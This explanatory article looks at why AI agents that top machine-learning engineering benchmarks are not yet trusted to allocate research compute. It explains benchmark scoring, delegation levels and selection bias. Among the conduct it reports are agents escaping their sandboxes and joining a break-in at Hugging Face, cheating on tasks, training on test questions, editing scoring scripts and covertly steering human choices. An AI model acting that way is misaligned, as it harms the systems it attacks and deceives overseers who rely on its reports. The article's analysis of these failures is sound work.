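# Why AI systems that beat machine-learning engineering benchmarks are not yet trusted to run research compute

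## What does it mean to trust an AI system with research compute?

Research compute is the processors that an organisation sets aside for experiments on AI systems, as distinct from those that serve its users or carry out the final training of a product. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built for drawing images that also suit the arithmetic of machine learning. Researchers measure their use in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU held for one hour, so eight GPUs running for ten hours use eighty GPU-hours. An H100-hour is one hour on an Nvidia H100, a common GPU in AI research. For most of the field's history, only people decided what ran on these machines. AI companies now also let AI agents write, start and interpret experiments, so they must decide how much of the compute an agent may control.

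*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines an agent as a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. A language model alone produces text. In an agent, the model writes a command, an ordinary program executes it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit. The scaffold is the software around the model that executes the commands and holds the instructions, memory and budget. It determines what the agent can access. The same model could edit only a single file in one scaffold and start jobs on a thousand GPUs in another.

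The best AI agents now outperform people on narrow engineering work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks each new model to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports average speedups of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Yet Anthropic also writes that large gaps persist in Claude's judgement about goals. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues found in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that people at the leading companies still set the higher-level research directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Agents that match or beat experts on benchmarks such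 as RE-Bench have also written papers that experts reject.

Companies treat people in a similar way. At Anthropic, by its own description, a new employee gets a broken export button to fix, a more experienced one gets a vague problem such as a network that slows down under load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. A manager who promotes someone takes good work at one level as evidence of how they will do at the next. That inference has a long track record with people but not with agents, so a 52x speedup on a fixed exercise may be weak evidence of how well an agent would choose next quarter's project.

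### One study from start to finish

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks in six stages, which the glossary site Envisioning lists as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. A small example study with invented numbers illustrates what happens during these stages.

A team trains language models on web text that contains many near-copies of the same pages. One member suspects that removing the copies would give a better model for the same cost. The team has to decide whether to test this or another idea, such as changing the mix of code and prose or the order of the documents. It cannot test them all, and no program can score the choice when the team makes it.

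Next the team has to decide what would count as an answer. It chooses four versions of the data, one untouched and three with progressively stricter removal. It plans three training runs per version, each from different random starting values, because a single run can come out ahead by luck. Each run uses eight H100s for twenty hours, or 160 H100-hours, so the twelve runs use 1,920 H100-hours in total. One run per version would use only 640, but the team couldn't tell a real effect from luck. Ten per version would use 6,400 and probably give more certainty than anyone needed.

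Only then does anyone write code: a script that finds near-copies, settings for twelve runs, a check that no test questions have slipped into the training text. Somebody starts the jobs, watches them and restarts the one that crashes overnight. Mistakes at this stage mostly come to light quickly, since a script runs or fails and the training error falls or doesn't. (Not always. A script with a bug that deletes every short document also runs.)

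Then the results come back. The middle setting beats the untouched data by half a point on the team's test, but runs with identical settings differ by almost as much. The strictest setting does worse than no removal. Strict removal may throw away useful text, or the script may have the bug with the short documents. Deciding which explanation to believe, and whether the answer is worth another 160 H100-hours, is harder than computing the averages. The team writes up the results and decides whether to drop the idea, repeat the middle setting with more runs, or try it on a model ten times larger, which would take many times the compute.

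### Engineering and judgement

Research engineers and research scientists share this work at most frontier AI companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes research engineers as writing code, monitoring runs, looking for bugs and efficiency gains, and building datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, rank research ideas and allocate compute. The roles overlap in practice, and both involve reading results. The report counts analyzing results as engineer-style work but interpreting unexpected results as the scientist's.

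Engineering differs from judgement mostly in how quickly and easily anyone can tell good work from bad. Anthropic's speedup exercise has a goal and a measure fixed in advance, so a timer and a set of checks are enough to evaluate the work within minutes. The decision to use 1,920 H100-hours on near-copies has no such check, because even if the study succeeds, the team never learns what it would have found by using those hours elsewhere. This difference also affects what researchers can test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) observes that current evaluations of AI research ability mostly cover tasks related to software engineering.

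People who build models tend to see more automation in engineering tasks than in the more conceptual parts of research. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), the researchers interviewed all expected automation over the following five years to centre on coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, nine core contributors each rated eleven kinds of task on a five-level scale of AI autonomy. Experimentation and deployment reached level 4, at which the AI plans, executes and iterates within objectives that people define. The design of model architectures and learning algorithms sat at level 2 and never went above 3. Nine people rating their own workflow is thin evidence about AI in general, and the ratings record how much the team delegated rather than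 how well the agents would have done with more.

Anthropic suggests that research taste could be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. It also argues that most progress in AI is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, much of the work that advances the field is closer to engineering than its reputation suggests. But somebody still has to decide what to scale up, and a mistake in that decision is expensive.

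### What an experiment uses up

Besides costing money, the study keeps other people from using the machines. Suppose the team in the example shares 64 H100s with the rest of its group. Eight of its runs fit at once and the other four follow, so the study takes forty hours. Nobody else can run anything for the first twenty hours, and half the GPUs are still unavailable for the next twenty. A colleague who needs more than 32 GPUs has to wait the full forty hours, and if the design of a larger run depends on her result, that run is delayed too.

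More staff would not make up for a shortage of compute. Pistillo and colleagues cite an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown for the estimate that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the compute would probably make less progress than companies make today. Agents make the problem worse. When an experiment took a week to write, researchers had a reason not to test weak ideas. Anthropic now says that carrying out an experiment takes almost no human time, but it still takes compute.

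Somebody also has to read the results. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science without supplying any scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, drafts and proofs that the two researchers expect would take them months to review in full.

Restricting agents can also waste time and compute, however. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. An agent that must ask before every run can leave its GPUs idle all night, so a company might want to let it make more of the decisions even while doubting its research taste.

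### Competence and conduct

Trusting an agent with a compute budget means believing that it will spend the compute well, report the result correctly, and stay within what people authorised it to do. The first two are questions of competence, and the third is one of conduct.

Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues report failures of both competence and conduct in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). On competence, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days to complete. On conduct, current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. A false result is a failure of competence whatever its cause, because somebody will plan the next experiment around it. It is also a failure of conduct if the agent got the number by editing a scoring script it had been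 told to leave alone.

An agent can be competent without respecting its limits, or the reverse. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, agents escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts and shares AI models and datasets. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who describe the incident, point out that it also involved days of sustained, coordinated work by agents acting on their own. The reverse is probably more common, where an agent stays within its budget but spends all of it on runs that could never have answered the question.

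Poor choices and bad conduct also require different safeguards. A cap on GPU-hours limits the loss from poor choices even if no one understands why the agent made them, but it helps against bad conduct only if the agent cannot bypass it. Pistillo and colleagues worry that agents with authority over research could approve wasteful safety experiments or use compute to improve their own hacking skills, though these scenarios are hypothetical. Approving wasteful experiments would look to a reviewer much like ordinary poor choices. Pistillo and colleagues also expect misalignment (the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend) to be harder to detect in high-level decisions than in narrow tasks.

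### Degrees of delegation

Both questions grow with the amount of compute that an agent can commit without asking. Four degrees cover most of the range.

| Degree | What the agent does | What people keep | Compute at the agent's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting | Proposes code or edits | Every decision to run anything | None |
| Executing | Writes and runs an experiment that people have specified | The question, the design, the verdict on the result | Little beyond the assigned run |
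| Choosing | Picks its own experiments toward a set goal | The goal, the budget, the verdict on the project | The project's budget |
| Allocating | Divides a cluster among projects | Broad aims, and perhaps a veto | The cluster |

Much of the work that companies describe in public is execution. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports OpenAI's announcement of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and 5.7 by November, according to Pistillo and colleagues, but these figures don't show who chose the work.

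Agents have also chosen experiments, within limits. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the performance gap between the weak supervisor working alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to AI-assisted research in mathematics and machine learning, describes a similar arrangement for ordinary projects. The agent works for hours or days from a researcher's plan, under rules such as changing one variable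 per experiment and running quick sanity checks before full benchmarks. The guide also warns that the agent may follow an unproductive direction for too long, especially when the plan lacks detail.

Pistillo and colleagues distinguish direction-setting, which is choosing questions and experiments, from authorization, which is approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse, such as a costly training run. An agent with a project budget does some direction-setting but no authorization. An agent in charge of allocating a cluster's compute would do both.

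Published figures on how much work AI systems lead do not show how far companies trust them to make decisions. On Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, an AI system "leads" a task at level 4, where it completes most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues take this to mean that companies are increasingly handing off important decisions, including safety assessments and deployment. The figure does not support that conclusion, since a person still approves the output at level 4, and elsewhere in their report they call decision-making the least advanced part of the handover.

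A high degree of delegation does not prove ability either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can change without changing the model, so a careless company can give a poor agent a cluster while a cautious one keeps a very capable agent on assigned experiments. Compute allocation is a more direct sign of trust. Toner and colleagues propose tracking how much compute goes to AI-designed versus human-designed experiments, as an indication of how far company leaders trust agents' research taste. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose how much experimental compute agents can allocate at their own discretion.

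Even that figure could understate the agents' influence. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. A company may have a human committee decide how to divide its cluster, but the committee may approve whatever the agent proposes.

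## What do machine-learning engineering benchmarks measure?

The evidence that agents match experts at machine-learning engineering comes mostly from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of machine-learning tasks. Its builders supply a goal and a scoring program for each task in advance, and they set the limits on time and hardware. If the study of near-copied web pages were a benchmark task, someone would already have chosen the question, the four versions of the data and the test, leaving the agent to write the scripts and run the jobs.

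RE-Bench compares agents with people most directly. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, published it in November 2024. MLE-bench covers building predictive models, PaperBench covers repeating published experiments, and PostTrainBench covers turning a raw language model into a useful assistant.

### The seven tasks of RE-Bench

METR calls the tasks environments, because each one comes as a working computer with its files in place.

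| Environment | What the agent or expert has to do | Raw result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing what it does | Runtime |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast GPU program for a running-total calculation | Runtime |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations is scrambled | Prediction error |
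| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best model size and training length for a much larger run | Closeness of the prediction |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that fills in missing words without using division or exponentials | Prediction error |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train a small, old language model to answer questions | Share of answers that a judge model prefers |
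| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontests | Write the scaffold with which GPT-3.5 solves programming problems in the language Rust | Share of problems solved |

Each environment gives the agent written instructions, a starting solution that works slowly or badly, and up to eight H100s. In most environments, the agent can run the scoring program at any time, so it can test a change and use the score to decide whether to keep it. It does not see the reference solution, a strong answer the task's author prepared beforehand.

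For the human baseline, METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts, or about ten per environment. The experts improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. The tasks were therefore hard but feasible within a working day, and the reference solution was a high standard for people new to the problem.

### From a raw result to a score

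Seconds, prediction errors and win rates cannot go into one average, so METR first converts each raw result to a common scale:

score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

Here "start" is the starting solution's result and "reference" is the result of the task author's reference solution. An agent that returns the starting solution unchanged scores 0, one that matches the reference solution scores 1, and one that beats it scores above 1.

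In a made-up example, the fine-tuning script takes 400 seconds at the start and 100 seconds in the reference solution, and an agent gets it down to 200. METR scores runtimes on a logarithmic scale, so every halving counts the same. The reference solution halves the starting time twice and the agent halves it once, so the agent scores (log 200 − log 400) / (log 100 − log 400) = 0.5. At 50 seconds it would score 1.5. With plain seconds instead of logarithms, the two results would score 0.67 and 1.17.

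The scale is useful for averaging, but its numbers depend on choices like this one, on how bad the starting solution was, and on how hard the task's author worked on the reference solution. A group that gets "twice the score" of another has moved twice as far from the starting solution on METR's scale, which doesn't mean it is twice as good at research engineering.

### Two, eight and 32 hours

METR gave agents and experts the same total time per environment and compared their scores. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts, but with eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over separate attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

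The agents in these results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, both long since replaced, but the pattern helps to explain what the benchmark measures. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and one agent wrote a faster GPU program than any of the experts did. An expert who spends the first hour reading unfamiliar code has little to show after two hours, but after eight has benefited from that reading. The agents of 2024 gained much less from extra time on one attempt, and did better by starting again.

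### Why many short attempts raise the score

Starting again helps because METR kept only the best attempt. Suppose an agent's two-hour attempt scores 0 seven times in ten, 0.3 twice in ten and 1 once in ten (invented numbers again), for an average of 0.16. In 32 hours it can make sixteen attempts. The chance that at least one scores 1 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, and the chance that the best score is 0.3 is about 18%. The expected best score is therefore about 0.87, more than five times the average, though the agent is no better at a single attempt.

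Keeping the best attempt also favors erratic agents over steady ones. An agent that scores 0.5 every time averages three times as much as the agent above, but after sixteen attempts its best score is still 0.5.

The experts benefited from this rule too, since their 32-hour score was the best of four eight-hour attempts by different people. But four days of expert time is expensive, whereas an agent can make sixteen attempts overnight if there are enough machines. The rule also requires a way to identify the best attempt. On RE-Bench, the scoring program does this at almost no cost.

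### Kaggle competitions

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts directly in *MLE-bench*. Their benchmark consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The agent receives a competition's description and data, and has 24 hours to train a model and submit predictions, using a machine with one Nvidia A10, a much weaker GPU than an H100. A grading program then ranks the predictions on the competition's old leaderboard, as if the agent had entered at the time.

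The main score is the share of attempts that would have won a Kaggle medal. The medal thresholds vary with the number of entrants. A bronze requires a place in the top 40% when fewer than 250 teams entered, and in the top 10% when a thousand or more did. The score therefore compares agents with real human competitors, but it somewhat favors the agents because they can often use newer methods than the original entrants had.

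The best agent in 2024, o1-preview in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. When it had eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of them. If its chance had been 16.9% in every competition, that figure would have been 1 − 0.831⁸, or about 77%. The actual gain was much smaller because the agent's chances varied so much between competitions. Extra attempts helped in the few where it sometimes won a medal, but in many others it had almost no chance however often it tried.

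The formula that Chan and colleagues use for this takes the number of runs, n, and the number of those that won a medal, c. It gives the chance that k runs drawn at random include at least one medal:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If one of 16 runs wins a medal, pass@1 is about 6% and pass@8 is 50%. If none does, both are zero. The benchmark's score is the average over all competitions.

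Repeated attempts helped the agents more than longer ones. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with 24 hours for each and in 11.8% with 100 hours. With six separate 24-hour attempts, 144 hours in total, it won medals in 17.0%. But during a run the agent never sees its score and can check only whether its file has the right format, so someone who knows the hidden answers has to pick out the winning submission.

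The scaffold mattered about as much as the model. GPT-4o scored 8.7% with AIDE, but 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its solution until time ran out, while the other two often let it stop early, sometimes within minutes. The score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a low score may only mean that the agent stopped early.

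### Repeating published experiments

A Kaggle competition gives an agent a single score, but a research paper contains many claims, and an agent may reproduce only some of them. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores agents on how much of a paper they reproduce. It uses 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. The agent gets the paper and a page of clarifications, but may not look at the original code. It must write its own code, including one script that runs everything, which the evaluators then run on a fresh machine.

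Each paper has a rubric in the form of a tree. The top requirement is that the submission reproduce the paper's main contributions, and each branch splits this into narrower requirements until a grader can answer yes or no. Some of these final items cover only whether the code looks right, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. The rubrics have 8,316 such items in total. Items are weighted by importance, and a paper's score is the weighted share that the submission satisfies. An agent can therefore earn a fair number of points for sensible code that never produces the right result.

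Each rubric took several weeks to develop with one of the paper's authors. Grading one submission by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a language model instead, at about $66 per submission. On submissions that people had also graded, the model scored 0.83 on F1, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. That is good enough for comparing agents, but much less reliable than a direct measurement such as run time.

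The best agent in the 2025 tests scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, an agent running on OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while the best of three attempts by machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work. The agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes out of an allowed twelve hours, which suggests that few of them ran anything close to the full experiments.

### Training a small model

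*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of the four benchmarks to a job that AI companies need done. A newly trained language model, called a base model, can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant through further training. The benchmark gives an agent one of four small base models and one of seven tests, which range from school arithmetic to health advice. The agent has ten hours on one H100 to raise the model's score on that test. It gets no starter code or training data, but it can search the web for both. It may not train on the test questions or hand in a different model.

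In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a base model from Google's Gemma family at writing short Python functions. Before the agent trained it, the model got none of them right. The agent found a public dataset, filtered out examples that resembled the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job was too long for the time available and stopped after nearly six hours, 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, fixed a missing-file error, and used the remaining time for another round of training. The run took nine hours and twenty minutes, and the final model solved 37.3% of the problems.

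The best agent in March 2026, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all the models and tests. The base models averaged 7.5%, and the developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. On RE-Bench's scale, with the base models at 0 and the official versions at 1, that is a score of 0.36. (The average gives more weight to tests on which the official versions improved less, so competition mathematics counts about three times as much as function calling, the skill of writing correct commands for other software.)

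Some of that 0.36 did not require much machine learning. Rank and colleagues tested the untrained base models with a few worked examples in the prompt and without the usual chat formatting. The models averaged 18.1%, or 0.24 on the same scale. Base models often lose points because they answer in the wrong format, and examples in the prompt correct this without any training. Part of the agents' score after ten hours probably came from the same correction.

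Agents sometimes beat the official versions on a single test. One running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought a Gemma model to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scores 67%. The agent had only that test to improve on, while Google's team wanted a model that was good at many things. The 89% was also the agent's best result. Its average on function calling across the four base models and repeated runs was 30.8%, with enormous variation.

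### Anthropic's training-code task

On a speedup exercise with the same form as RE-Bench's fine-tuning task, Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3x and Claude Mythos Preview about 52x, compared with 4x for a skilled researcher. Anthropic warns against reading the 52x as a speedup anyone would get in real training.

Slow starting code leaves more room for improvement, and many people have usually already worked on the speed of a company's production code. Comparing models with each other, and with a person, on the same code is more informative. If the human's 4x speedup were the reference solution on a logarithmic RE-Bench scale, Opus 4 would score about 0.8 and Mythos Preview about 2.9. The newer model is still clearly better on that scale, but its result looks less dramatic than a 52x speedup.

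The human figure estimates what a researcher would reach in four to eight hours of work, and does not show what the same researcher would reach in a month. On RE-Bench, longer time budgets favoured people over AI systems, at least in 2024.

### Where scores stand in late 2026

Scores have risen quickly on most of these tasks, though published results for the newest models are incomplete. On PostTrainBench, agents running on Anthropic's models went from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2% with Opus 4.6 a few months later. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on agents for post-training, reports 36.48% for an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 0.8 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 44.81% for the official model and 4.52% for the untrained one. This result covers only one of the small base models, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier averages,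 but the gap to the official model has clearly narrowed. The widest gap on a single test was in creative writing, where the agent's model scored 13.57% and the official one 49.20%. On function calling, the agent's model scored higher, with 93.5% against 84%.

According to the online digest *AI Research Highlights*, a system called ML-Master 2.0 scored 56.44% on MLE-bench, more than three times the best score of 2024. The figure is second-hand, and the digest does not include the number of attempts or the amount of hardware the system used.

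The best recent evidence on RE-Bench is indirect. METR included RE-Bench's tasks in the set it uses to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR can measure without new tasks. RE-Bench's eight-hour tasks are well within that range. But a time horizon is an estimate across many kinds of software work, so it cannot replace a new comparison with experts on RE-Bench's seven environments.

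Progress on reproducing papers has been less even. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun everything to confirm the results. Agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later, according to Anthropic, they had saturated the benchmark, meaning that the best systems scored too high for it to distinguish them. Reproduction is still hard without the original code and outside machine learning. *PaperBenchX* (2026), from UniPat AI, contains 93 reproduction tasks in fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics, most of which require specialised scientific software. Its tests covered ten combinations of model and scaffold, with models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

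The best of the ten agents fully reproduced 13 of the 93 results (14%), earning more than 90% of the rubric's points on each. For 71 of the results, no agent reached that threshold. Average rubric scores ranged from 27.53% to 59.08%. Agents often built a plausible model and got the simulation to run, but failed to show that its output supported the paper's claim. Readers can easily mistake an average score of 59% for evidence that agents reproduce more than half of the papers.

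### Benchmarks that developers have left behind

Once a benchmark is saturated, a developer learns little from running it on a new model. Anthropic considers both CORE-Bench and SWE-bench saturated. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports from open-source software, and models went from solving a few percent of its problems to saturating it in two years. A saturated score can still be below 100%, because some questions contain errors or have no solution.

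System cards, the reports developers publish on how they tested a new model, show this turnover in benchmarks. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, reports tests of the model's research autonomy on a hard subset of SWE-bench and two internal suites of research tasks. One suite covered GPU programs, time-series forecasting, language-model training, a new compiler and two reinforcement learning tasks, in which a model is trained by trial and reward. Most of these tasks resemble RE-Bench environments.

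Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no sections on those suites. Its assessment of research autonomy covers an internal measure called CoBench, indicators of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, and external testing. The coding section uses newer variants of SWE-bench, and none of the four benchmarks discussed here has its own heading. Saturation is probably part of the reason, because a task on which the model beats the human reference thirteen times over can no longer help anyone decide whether the next model is dangerous. Overall, the card concludes that the model remains well below the capability of Anthropic's own researchers and engineers.

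That judgement is compatible with the 52x result if the exercises cover only part of what researchers do. The company was assessing its own product, but the card reports that METR's external testing was consistent with that judgement.

### What the tasks have in common

All of these tasks have a stated goal. The agent may have to find its own method, and on PostTrainBench its own data, but it never has to decide whether a faster script or a better function-calling score is worth having. In PaperBench and PaperBenchX, the paper already contains the claim the agent has to support.

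Each task also has a scorer, and much of the human judgement has gone into building it. UniPat AI's experts spent more than 1,000 hours on the PaperBenchX tasks, choosing claims that an agent could test and deciding what evidence would support them. The near-copies team did the same kind of work when it chose four versions of the data and three runs of each, but on a benchmark, people finish this work before the agent starts. A scorer can also have loopholes. Some agents on PostTrainBench trained on the test questions or submitted a model that someone else had already post-trained.

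These benchmarks use little compute by the standards of AI companies. A PostTrainBench attempt uses at most ten H100-hours, which cost up to about $30 to rent, so an agent that wastes half its allowance wastes at most about $15. By comparison, one of the twelve training runs in the near-copies example used 160 H100-hours, and the official post-training of a model can take thousands of GPU-hours.

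Retries on small hardware take little compute, and the scorer can identify the best attempt. If an agent writes sixteen versions of a GPU program, it can keep the fastest correct one and discard the rest. In the near-copies study, sixteen repeats would use 30,720 H100-hours. Keeping only the best repeat would also invalidate the result, because runs with identical settings differed by almost as much as the effect the team was looking for.

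## Why might a high score not carry over to research?

An agent that tops a machine-learning benchmark could still be a poor researcher for at least three reasons. The benchmark's scoring program may do part of the research for it. Developers may have trained it hardest on the skills that are easiest to measure. The score may also overstate how well the agent did on the benchmark's own tasks, because the agent cheated or the tests missed faults that a person would notice. All three can be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about what better models will change.

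### The scorer does part of the research

The study of near-copied web pages could be either a benchmark task or a research question. As a benchmark task, its instructions might read:

> This folder holds a set of web pages, a filter that removes near-copies, and a script that trains a small model on the remaining pages and prints its test score. Change the filter to get the highest score you can in eight hours.

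As a research question, it might be a short message from a team leader:

> I suspect that near-copies are hurting our models. Find out whether we should remove them.

An agent can do well on the benchmark version without understanding anything about near-copies. It tightens the filter, runs the script, and keeps the change if the score rises. In the research version, there is no score until the agent decides what to measure. It has to find a test that reflects what the team wants from its models and choose how many times to repeat each run. It also has to pick a model small enough for the compute budget but large enough to be informative, since changes that help small models often do nothing for large ones.

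The trial and error that works on the benchmark can produce a false finding in the study. Suppose runs with identical settings vary by luck with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and an agent tries sixteen filters that have no real effect. The best of sixteen random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning filter will seem to add about 0.7 points, more than the half point that the team in the example saw. This luck slightly inflates a benchmark score, but in the study it could lead the team to change the training data of its next large model for no good reason.

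Failure is also harder to recognise without a scorer. When a change to the filter lowers the benchmark score, the agent can undo it and has lost only a few minutes. If the study finds no effect, near-copies may be harmless, but the filter may also have a bug, the test may be too coarse, or the effect may appear only in larger models. Good ideas often take several tries to work, so an agent that drops every idea after one flat result will miss them, but it will use up its budget if it never drops any.

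Sometimes the hard part of research is seeing that a method also solves a problem it wasn't invented for. Around 1960, Robert Gallager devised a way to correct errors in transmitted messages, and it did well on a clear measure of success, the number of errors left over. In 1982, Judea Pearl proposed belief propagation, a general method for reasoning with probabilities. Radford Neal recognised only in 1996 that the two methods were the same. More programmers or faster computers would probably not have helped much, since people can work through small cases by hand. But an agent that compared Pearl's problem with every published paper might have found Gallager's method in an afternoon. Wide reading could partly make up for weak research taste, provided that someone poses the problem.

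The agents in Anthropic's weak-supervision project succeeded with a scoring rubric written by people, which fits this explanation. But nobody ran the same agents on the same problem without a scorer, so the project does not show how much the scorer contributed.

If agents do well on benchmarks mainly because they are given a scorer, they should do much better on an open question once someone gives them a good metric. Without one, they should usually write working code but then choose the wrong test or number of runs, or misinterpret the results. Extra attempts should help little, because the agents can't tell which was best. If agents did equally well with and without a metric, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

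### Developers train what they can measure

The selection argument is about how models acquire their skills. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. METR's *Research Update* (2025) cites the popularity of this method as a reason to expect AI systems to do better on tasks that a program can score than on tasks it can't.

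Developers also hill-climb on benchmarks, trying many changes to a model and keeping those that raise its scores. In *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter from Google DeepMind confirmed that the company does this on notable benchmarks and thought it likely that there was some overfitting, meaning gains on the test that don't extend beyond it. The commenter denied that the company deliberately trained on test questions, and expected benchmarks for agents to remain useful until they approached saturation, which some have since reached.

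A small calculation gives the size of the bias. Suppose a developer has 100 possible changes to its training method. Each affects a measured skill, such as writing fast GPU programs, and an unmeasured one, such as noticing that an experiment is pointless. Let *r* be the correlation between the two effects, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the developer picks the change with the best measured effect, and both effects follow bell curves, then

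expected gain in the unmeasured skill = *r* × gain in the measured skill

where both gains are in standard deviations. The best of 100 random draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With *r* = 0.3, the unmeasured skill improves by only about 0.75. The developer repeats this choice many times, and the measured skill moves further ahead each time, although both keep improving. Anyone who uses benchmark scores to estimate progress in general will then overestimate it.

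People in online debates about AI timelines have called the unmeasured skills "dark matter". Their examples include working out what matters in a messy situation, talking a problem through with a colleague, and asking about an unclear request instead of guessing. A person who scored as well as a top model on coding tests could usually do a programmer's job, because such people have mostly learned the rest of the work too, but the same may not be true of a model whose developer selected it for its scores.

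GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions often cited in these debates. About eighteen months later, the best models outperformed PhD-level experts. Supporters of the selection argument think that models improved much less as research assistants than their scores did, because GPT-4 already knew a great deal of science and the later models still needed constant guidance.

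The main reply is that such predictions have a poor record. Experts have repeatedly argued that language models could not do some task without a new kind of design, and language models then did it a year or two later. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test reasoning on unfamiliar patterns, models made little progress until 2024 and then improved quickly. People who make this reply ask sceptics whether "taste" is something a model either has or lacks, how anyone could measure it, and how they know it hasn't been improving all along.

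That record is weaker evidence than it seems. ARC-AGI is itself a benchmark, so developers could work on it as soon as it existed, and the selection argument also implies that a skill will improve once someone starts scoring it. A skill that improved while nobody was training for it would be better evidence for the reply. Still, the reply has some force, because skills that are unmeasured now could be measured later. METR raises the possibility that language models could judge qualities such as good documentation well enough to provide a training signal. If they can also judge experimental design, developers could train for that too.

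The main dispute is therefore over how far skills carry over from scored tasks to unscored ones. In a discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a commenter wrote that their remaining case for long timelines increasingly depended on two possibilities. One was that progress might stay limited to formally verifiable work, and that such work would be too little to automate much of AI research. The other was that progress might not extend to the messiness of the real world. The commenter added that the evidence was going against them.

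If the selection argument is right, each new model will improve more on benchmarks than in judgement, and a neglected skill will catch up soon after developers find a way to score it. If experienced researchers instead found agents' judgement improving as fast as their scores, without any new training aimed at it, *r* would have to be close to 1, and benchmark progress would be a fair guide to agents' other skills.

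### Code that passes the tests but fails review

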